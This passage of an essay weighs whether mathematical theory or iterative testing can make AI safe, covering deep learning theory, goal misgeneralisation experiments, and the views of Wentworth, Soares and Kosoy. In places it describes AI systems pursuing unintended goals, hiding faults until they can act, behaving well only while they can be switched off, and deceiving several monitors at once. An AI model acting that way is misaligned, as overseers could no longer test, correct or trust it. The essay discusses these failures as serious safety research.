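If η = 0.1 and s = 19, each step multiplies x by −0.9, so the weight jumps from one side of the minimum to the other but gets closer each time. If s = 21, each step multiplies x by −1.1 and the jumps grow without limit. The threshold is s = 2/η, which here is 20.

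In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that when they computed each step from the whole training set, the sharpness of real networks rose to about this border, 2/η, and hovered there while the error kept falling over time. The bowl model predicts that training should blow up at this point. Alex Damian and colleagues explained in 2022 why it doesn't. In a real network, the growing jumps push the weights towards flatter regions, which lowers the sharpness again. Cohen and colleagues later turned this idea into equations that closely predict the path of the weights in realistic networks.

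That is a precise mathematical description of something deep networks do, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that deep learning "resists" such descriptions. But the description is narrow. The best results are for training on the whole dataset at once, whereas developers normally use small batches. Nobody has explained why sharpness rises in realistic networks, or exactly how it affects generalisation.

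Simon and colleagues also reply to the objection that able people have tried for decades without finding a theory. They say deep learning's practical success is recent, theorists now have far more to measure, and major sciences have usually taken several decades to develop. This reply is reasonable, but it could excuse many more years of failure. More usefully, they list ten open problems that they expect theorists to solve within a decade, a prediction readers will be able to check.

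They respond to the objection that language models are too complicated by arguing that a theory of one part can be useful without a theory of the whole. They compare this to fluid in a pipe. Engineers can use a single number, the Reynolds number, to predict whether the flow will be turbulent, even though calculating the turbulent flow itself is extremely difficult.

The paper also accepts something close to Hendrycks and Woodside's claim that vision is not a mathematics problem. It asks readers to try writing down a function that tells dogs from cats from their pixel values, and says people invented deep learning because this is difficult. Hendrycks and Woodside are right that this function is hard to write down, but a theory of how networks learn does not have to include it, just as the Reynolds number does not describe the path of the water.

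Another objection is that AI will understand itself before people do. Simon and colleagues answer that theory is already useful, that AI working alone is unlikely to solve the problem suddenly, and that people overseeing AI will need a theory they can read. *Quick Paper Review* calls this their weakest reply, largely because its author doubts that theory is useful now. The prediction about AI working alone also has little evidence behind it. Still, the objection doesn't support premise 2, because if AI systems found a theory of deep learning, that would show that such a theory exists.

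### The 2026 debate on LessWrong

The same author wrote *the other paper that killed deep learning theory*, and complained in *Quick Paper Review* that learning mechanics mostly explains facts people already know. The review also points out that the programme leaves a lot out, since it does not try to work out which algorithm a particular network has learned.

One commenter thought that if sophisticated theories of training explain so little about frontier models, the important structure is probably in the data. The reviewer replied that generalisation also depends on the biases of the network and its training, and asked why anyone should assume that an adequate explanation exists. This last question is the core of premise 2, and neither side had evidence to settle it.

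Dmitry Vaintrob, who works on theories of wide networks, objected to judging a young theory by how little it explains so far. He imagined people trying to work out whether the sun will destroy the earth using only physics from before the Second World War. None of their tools would fully explain the sun, but physicists eventually explained it by improving those tools. The reviewer answered that physicists then already knew what the sun was made of and had a good idea of how it produced energy. Deep learning theory has no comparable account of how training produces capable networks. The reviewer is right about the history, but still wanted much more investment in theory.

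A few days after the review, the reviewer partly changed position in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. The post traces µP to two lines of research. In one, theorists studied infinitely wide networks. The best-known version of these networks had a serious flaw, because its weights barely move during training and it cannot learn new features. Around 2018 several groups found a version that does learn features, but only for two-layer networks. In the other line, a team at Google Brain calculated how signals pass through deep networks before training. Greg Yang, who had collaborated with a member of that team, drew on both lines.

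The reviewer had attributed µP to Yang's individual brilliance, but now recognised a tradition that had made "cumulative progress" and whose predictions had held up in practice. We would expect this kind of progress if the problem is hard but has mathematical structure. The example is somewhat weaker than the post suggests, because Kosson and colleagues found that µP's central assumption holds only early in training. The reviewer also still considers a theory of why networks generalise, or of which features they learn, "far from established".

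### Singular learning theory

A commenter on that post asked whether singular learning theory had already explained generalisation. Sumio Watanabe's theory starts from the fact that many settings of a network's weights can compute the same function. A Bayesian learner considers all settings at once and gives more credence to those that fit the data, so it will favour functions that many settings produce. Supporters argue that these are usually the simpler ones.

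For example, suppose a model has one weight, w, and its error grows as w² near the best value, w = 0. The settings with an error below 0.0001 then run from −0.01 to 0.01. If the error grows as w⁴ instead, they run from −0.1 to 0.1, a range ten times as wide. The width of the range is proportional to the error threshold raised to the power 1/2 in the first case and 1/4 in the second. The theory uses this power, called the learning coefficient, to measure complexity, so the second model counts as simpler even though both have one weight. Similarly, a network with a million weights can be much simpler than the number of weights implies, which would remove the puzzle about √(d/n) for a Bayesian learner.

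Actual training instead follows one path through the possible weights, guided by the slope of the error. A defender of the theory conceded in the comments that it shows why very large models need not generalise badly, but does not explain why trained ones generalise well. The defender expected the two kinds of learning to be closely related, but said this had yet to be shown.

The theory may also fail to describe Bayesian learning in realistic networks. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* accepts Watanabe's theorems but notes that they assume a fixed number of weights as the amount of data goes to infinity. In the worst case, a large network would need exponentially many examples before the theory's predictions became reliable. The theorems also require certain quantities to be exactly zero, whereas the corresponding quantities in real weight matrices shrink gradually. According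 to the post, the theory's prediction for a simplified model of such a matrix is not even approximately correct.

In reply to a similar criticism, the defender said that physicists often use such approximations successfully and that only experiments can show where they work. That is true, but it means that singular learning theory, though a promising account of why generalisation is possible, does not yet explain why it happens.

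### Explaining, predicting and guiding design

A theory can explain a phenomenon people have already observed, predict what nobody has yet measured, or guide what engineers build. Research on batch size, the number of examples per training step, has done some of each. Engineers had a rule of thumb that they should double the learning rate when they doubled the batch size. Theorists explained the rule by treating training as a continuous process with random noise. Sadhika Malladi and colleagues then extended the analysis to optimisers such as Adam and concluded that the learning rate should grow only with the square root of the batch size, so a batch four times as large would call for twice the learning rate.

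There is now good evidence that theory can explain several aspects of training after the fact, such as the edge of stability. The evidence is still poor for generalisation, the example Hendrycks and Woodside chose in 2022. Theorists have also made successful predictions, but mostly in restricted cases. For example, they can accurately predict the error on new data for networks that stay close to a linear approximation, but real networks often learn from fewer examples than that approximation would need. Theory guides design even more rarely, and mainly in the choice of training settings.

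The strong version of premise 2, that deep learning has no structure for mathematics to describe, is therefore wrong. A weaker version is still plausible. Mathematics may describe the mechanics of training, but the most important results may depend on the structure of natural data, which nobody knows how to describe well. Scaling laws are a good test of this weaker version. Their exponents set how quickly loss falls, and according to Simon and colleagues, no theory can yet reliably predict them from the data and the architecture alone.

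## Does the lesson carry over from capabilities to safety?

Theory's record on capabilities is evidence about safety only if premises 3 and 4 hold, meaning that safety researchers are shaping the same kind of system as capabilities researchers and can make it safe by building, testing and correcting it. Morgan Rogers questioned the whole inference in the comments under "A Bird's Eye View of the ML Field".

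### The exchange between Rogers and Woodside

Rogers agreed that theoretical approaches had failed at learning problems but called this "irrelevant for safety". Machine learning advances by improving scores, so its record would carry over only if safety meant finding a good score for safe behaviour. Rogers also wanted a theory of things like residual connections, to understand them rather than to improve performance. With such a theory, people could spot risks that benchmarks don't measure, or have grounds for trusting that those risks are absent.

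Woodside replied that there is far more capabilities research than safety research, so it is the best evidence of which methods shape machine learning systems. Proofs had largely failed in capabilities research, and he thought they would probably fail for safety too. He conceded that usable theory would be "a lot more ironclad" than engineering, and that anyone who thinks iteration can never ensure safety should work on theory, despite a strong prior that it won't succeed. He did not share that view of iteration himself.

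Woodside is right that safety and capabilities research deal with the same networks, but theory's poor record in capabilities is weaker evidence about safety than he suggests. That record partly reflects how rarely capabilities researchers needed theory, since they can usually test ideas easily and get a clear score. A theorist who derives a good learning rate a year after engineers have found it adds nothing to progress, even if the derivation is correct. In safety, some tests would be dangerous or uninformative, so theory could be worth having even if it is slow. The record is still some evidence against relying on theory, because theorists spent years trying to explain generalisation, which experiments hadn't explained either, and mostly failed.

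Rogers also pointed out that theory did shape machine learning systems for decades, until learned systems overtook them on capabilities. On this view, safety may require giving up some capability, much as privacy rules deny developers useful data. The view is coherent, but a company that chose a weaker system because people could analyse it would lose customers to one that chose the stronger system, unless regulation kept both from using it. A system that is easy to analyse can also still be unsafe.

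Finally, Rogers said that purely theoretical arguments had identified failures that later appeared in real systems, and mentioned attacks on image classifiers. Those attacks are mixed evidence for the claim, because Christian Szegedy and colleagues discovered by experiment in 2013 that tiny changes to an image could fool a deep network, and the explanations came afterwards. Goal misgeneralisation is a better example of what Rogers described.

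### A failure predicted in advance

Goal misgeneralisation happens when an AI system stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued that training could produce a system with its own objective. That objective would only have to produce good behaviour during training, and the behaviour it produced later could differ from what was intended. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) traces a similar distinction to Paul Christiano, who in 2018 separated systems that fail in a new situation because they become incompetent from systems that competently pursue something unintended.

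Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated the second kind of failure in 2022 with CoinRun, a simple platform game. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes the design. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so getting the coin and going to the end earned the same reward. When the team then placed the coin at random, the agents still got past the obstacles skilfully but ignored the coin and headed for the end of the level.

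Other environments gave similar results. Agents trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper-right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. In another game, agents needed keys to open chests, and there were twice as many chests as keys during training. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the proportions, the agents collected every key, though they could use only half of them. The researchers had specified the reward correctly for the training setting. *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes their definition of such an agent as one that "retains its capabilities out-of-distribution yet pursues the wrong goal".

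The argument came before the demonstration, and a perfect training score would not have revealed the problem. But the researchers built these environments so that two goals would coincide, so the results show that the failure is possible but are little evidence of how common it is. They also don't show that the agents contained the internal search for plans that most worried Hubinger and colleagues, because an agent that had only learned to run right would behave the same way.

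The 2019 argument also wasn't "theory" in Woodside's sense, since it was conceptual reasoning with no proof. It fits what Steinhardt called the Philosophy approach. Woodside could accept the whole episode and still say that mathematics rarely helps. The episode is harder to reconcile with a general preference for benchmark-driven research, because the idea came from people thinking about systems that did not yet exist.

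In 2025, Abdel Sadek and colleagues mathematically analyzed a mouse that should find cheese in mazes where the cheese is usually in one corner. The cheese is elsewhere in a fraction α of training mazes and a larger fraction β of mazes after deployment. In those mazes, running to the corner reduces total reward, which is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, by more than C. Because training is never perfect, the analysis assumes only that it finds some policy (a rule for choosing actions) whose average reward is within ε of the best possible. They proved that if α is no larger than ε, that policy may pursue the corner perfectly and fall short of the best possible average reward by more than β × C after deployment.

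For example, if α and ε are both 0.01, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average in training, so it counts as near-optimal. If β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, the same mouse loses more than 0.45 in deployment.

Their remedy is to train the mouse to minimise its highest regret in any maze, where regret is the gap between a policy's reward in a maze and the best achievable reward in that maze. An adversary keeps choosing the mazes where the mouse's regret is highest, so a mouse that runs to the corner gets many mazes with the cheese elsewhere. A mouse that can see the whole maze could in principle have zero regret in every maze. Any policy within ε of that ideal therefore loses at most ε of reward (0.01 in the example) in each maze, whatever mix of mazes it meets later.

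In small grid worlds, regret-based methods misgeneralised less than standard training, though they still sometimes failed. The proof is theory in the strict sense, and it gave safety researchers usable guidance, although regret-based training already existed for other purposes. It assumes that developers can train in situations that separate the two goals, and that the reward is correct in those situations. Both conditions are easy to meet with a mouse and cheese. For an AI system running part of a company, ensuring that the reward is correct would be a large part of the alignment problem.

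### Failures that testing does not reveal

John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) directly disputes premise 4. He argues that if people can see and correct the problems in AI systems, humanity probably survives anyway, so extra effort should go to the cases where that process fails. He describes several such cases.

In one example, a software executive pays programmers to reduce error messages on a dashboard. The programmers stop reporting errors, and the software fails silently. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs and training favours the ones they like. Wentworth thinks this works the same way, selecting for faults that raters miss as it fixes the ones they notice.

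In another example, someone asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator and gets one that works as advertised, but nobody thinks to ask whether it can easily be turned into a bomb. Wentworth also mentions leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but whose harm took decades to show. He borrows a further example from Christiano. People can use trial and error to find ways to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not to help Bob work out whether he *should*, because nobody has a way to score the answer.

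Joar Skalse and colleagues have proved a theorem related to this last worry. They call two measures of reward unhackable if improving a policy on one can never make it worse on the other. According to *The Veto Variable*, when every policy is allowed, including those that choose at random, two measures can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, and so useless as a guide. There are exceptions when the set of policies is restricted. The theorem means that for nearly any proxy, some change to a policy would improve its score on the proxy but make it worse on the real goal. We can't tell from the theorem whether training will find such a change.

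Wentworth makes a good case that iteration can fail. His advice about where to put effort is less convincing, because it treats the possibilities as more clear-cut than they are. One commenter replied that fields get good feedback at a range of speeds, and that researchers can often restate a problem in a testable form. Iteration might also be able to solve some problems that go unsolved because too few people work on them in time. And theory doesn't necessarily succeed where iteration fails. Scientists established the harm of leaded petrol, for example, by measuring lead in the environment and in people's blood.

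Wentworth's "Why Agent Foundations?" gives a positive reason to use mathematics. Agent foundations is research into what goals, agency and reasoning are, and he wants it to find "True Names", definitions that still hold when a powerful optimiser tries to exploit them. One example is mutual information, a measure from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Suppose x is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and y = x². The correlation between x and y is zero, even though x completely determines y. Their mutual information, however, is about 0.92 bits, and mutual information is zero only when two quantities are independent. With an equally robust definition of a goal, people could inspect a network for goals without being fooled by something that only resembles one.

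Nobody has such a definition. *Deconfusion*, a page on the aims of agent foundations, says the work "hasn't succeeded yet because we are still very confused". *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists obstacles, including that a real agent is part of the world it models and has to reason about itself as a physical system made of parts. Existing theorems can also fail to fit systems they seem to cover. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth recalls applying the coherence theorems, which imply that a system maximises some expected utility if nobody can trade with it in a way that drains its money. An ideal financial market seems to meet that condition, but he then found an economic result showing that a market need not be equivalent to a single utility-maximising agent. If applying the theorems to markets leads to mistakes, it is reasonable to be cautious about applying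 them to neural networks.

Nate Soares thinks a theory is necessary but is pessimistic about getting one in time. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), he argues that understanding AI well enough to direct it will also make it more capable, probably before we can direct it. He adds that regulators will struggle to tell real solutions from fake ones while the science is immature. His third obstacle, which bears most directly on premise 4, is that tests can't reproduce the situation that matters. In his example, you could make Bob mock dictator of a town to see whether he abuses power, but Bob knows the townspeople can still stop him. An AI system that could actually seize power would also be in a situation no laboratory test had reproduced, and only a theory of how it thinks could connect the tests to that situation.

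The theory would then have to work on the first critical try, and Soares notes that even very good theories often don't. Newtonian mechanics predicted almost everything people had measured, apart from small anomalies such as a drift in Mercury's orbit, but it would give the wrong course for a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light. His argument therefore counts almost as much against relying on theory as against relying on experiment. He recommends that humanity look for other routes, such as uploading human minds.

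A commenter objected by citing the Wright brothers, who started from published aerodynamic data, found that much of it was wrong, and built their own database while improving their gliders. They solved the problem of control once they had a glider good enough to test solutions on. Hendrycks and Woodside expect engineering to go this way. But the Wrights could survive many bad flights, and a glider can't hide its faults during a test. The comparison holds if AI systems become dangerous gradually and their faults show early. If a capable system hides its faults until it can act on them, Soares is right that passing earlier tests would prove little.

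### Kosoy's case for guarantees

Vanessa Kosoy is the main advocate of pursuing safety through theorems. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she proposes a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, in which people could prove that a particular design is aligned. She compares this to cryptography. A proof that a protocol is secure won't protect someone who uses their birthday as a password, but it reduces a long chain of guesses to a list of assumptions that people can check. She also argues that experiments alone can't show how results extend to new scales and designs. She thinks a theory would help even people who never calculate with it, as the concepts of heat and entropy help engineers think about engines.

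*AI alignment metastrategy* (2023) turns this into a plan. Kosoy would stop other work on capabilities as far as possible, develop the theory until it supports a design with high confidence, and only then run cautious experiments, returning to the theory if they fail. She contrasts this with the usual plan of finding a capability, aligning it, testing it and repeating. That plan needs a way to measure alignment, and a system that behaves well only while people can switch it off would pass the obvious tests. Kosoy wants experiments too, so her disagreement with Hendrycks and Woodside is partly about whether theory should come first.

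To achieve what she hopes for, Kosoy would need to prove that a specified, computationally feasible design learns what its user values and acts on those values, under assumptions that hold in the real world. Her candidate, Physicalist Superimitation, would infer a person's goals from their behavior and pursue those goals more effectively than the person does. In 2023 she called it "currently informal" and said "we have a long way to go" on the theory it depends on.

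The theorems proved since then are much more basic. Many of them concern nonrealizability, where the truth is not among the hypotheses a learner can consider. Any agent faces this problem if its world contains other agents as complex as itself. Kosoy's approach, infra-Bayesianism, uses hypotheses that describe only part of the world and assumes the worst about the rest. Suppose a player knows that one slot machine pays between 0.4 and 0.6 on average and another pays exactly 0.45. The first guarantees an average of only 0.4, so a cautious player chooses the second.

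A learner has to discover such facts by playing. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, October 2026) gave an efficient algorithm for one version of this problem. The learner chooses an option, an adversary chooses any outcome the true hypothesis allows, and the learner sees the result. The learner's regret is how far its total reward falls short of the best guarantee available to someone who knew the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak proved that regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T. No learner can do substantially better in the worst case. Ignoring constants, the shortfall is 100 after 10,000 rounds (0.01 per round) and 1,000 after a million (0.001 per round).

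This is progress on the agenda because Kosoy listed the computational cost of such learning as an open direction in 2023. Her other work since then includes regret bounds for a broader class of decision problems and a form of learning in which a prediction may contain several labels. But the efficient algorithm needs linear rewards, linear constraints and options that form a ball. Kosoy and Pathak proved that several small extensions are NP-hard, so no fast algorithm exists for those unless P = NP. They call the paper "a small step" towards alignment.

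The setting also leaves out irreversible mistakes, since every round starts afresh. Kosoy calls such mistakes traps and explains why ordinary guarantees fail when they are possible. If action A is disastrous in one possible world and action B is disastrous in another, a learner that can't tell which world it is in may choose the disastrous action and be unable to recover. Catastrophic risk from AI is mostly about traps, so a guarantee that excludes them doesn't cover the most important case.

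In May 2026, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues published the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. It had lower worst-case regret than classical agents in a test with unquantifiable uncertainty. It also learned to take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $1 million in that box only if it expects you to leave behind a visible $1,000. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only the closed box average $990,000, while people who take both average $11,000. This result matters for AI systems that people or other AIs try to predict, but the agent handles only small problems in which nothing carries over from one decision to the next.

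None of this applies to a large language model until someone shows that trained networks behave like the learners in the theorems. Kosoy finds it plausible that deep learning already approximates the kind of learner she is looking for, and lists deep learning theory as one way to find out. She gives this research low priority because academics already work on it and breakthroughs could speed up capabilities. Her programme therefore depends either on developers building AI differently or on other theorists succeeding at something like learning mechanics.

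### The reply from complex systems

Hendrycks and Woodside's main reply to this kind of research is in their third post, which predates most of it. They describe deep networks and the organisations that build them as complex systems, with many interacting parts and overall behaviour that can't be worked out by studying the parts separately. They cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who considers safety culture the most important factor to fix to prevent accidents. In their view, safety depends on many factors that multiply together. If a technical solution has a 90% chance of working but only a 10% chance that the leading developer uses it, the combined chance is 9%, and perfecting the solution raises that only to 10%.

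This is a strong argument against relying on a theorem alone, and Kosoy's plan is vulnerable to it because Kosoy asks the rest of the field to stop and wait. It is a weaker argument against theorems as such, since some, like Kosoy's regret bounds, describe a learner's behaviour as a whole and don't require anyone to analyse its parts separately. The argument also applies to experiments. If parts behave differently in combination, a safety method that works in a laboratory may not work in a deployed system that interacts with tools, users and other AIs.

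Hendrycks's later writing takes a similar view. His AI Safety Book calls safety a "wicked problem" that will need continuing, coordinated effort and strategies that change with circumstances. That is probably true of safety as a whole, but cryptography needs continuing effort too, and its proofs are still useful. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued that years of trying to reverse-engineer networks into mechanisms people can understand had produced little, and that so complex a system may not have an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They preferred to study and control larger patterns of activity in the network.

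Events have partly supported the view in Pragmatic AI Safety. Interpretability researchers have increasingly moved from trying to explain networks fully to more practical safety work. This shift is evidence about complete explanations of particular networks, which researchers had mostly sought through experiments. It is little evidence about whether theorems like Kosoy's can succeed, because a guarantee need not describe every mechanism inside a system.

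Kosoy argued in 2023 that developers could not complete even one round of the iterative plan without interpretability tools that detect any unintended motivation, and that nobody was close to having such tools. Hendrycks and Woodside would not require tools that reliable, because they expect several imperfect defences to make up for one another's failures. Whether they are right depends on how independent the defences are. Three monitors that each miss 10% of dangerous actions would together miss only 0.1% if their failures were unrelated, but still 10% if a system had learned to deceive all three in the same way.
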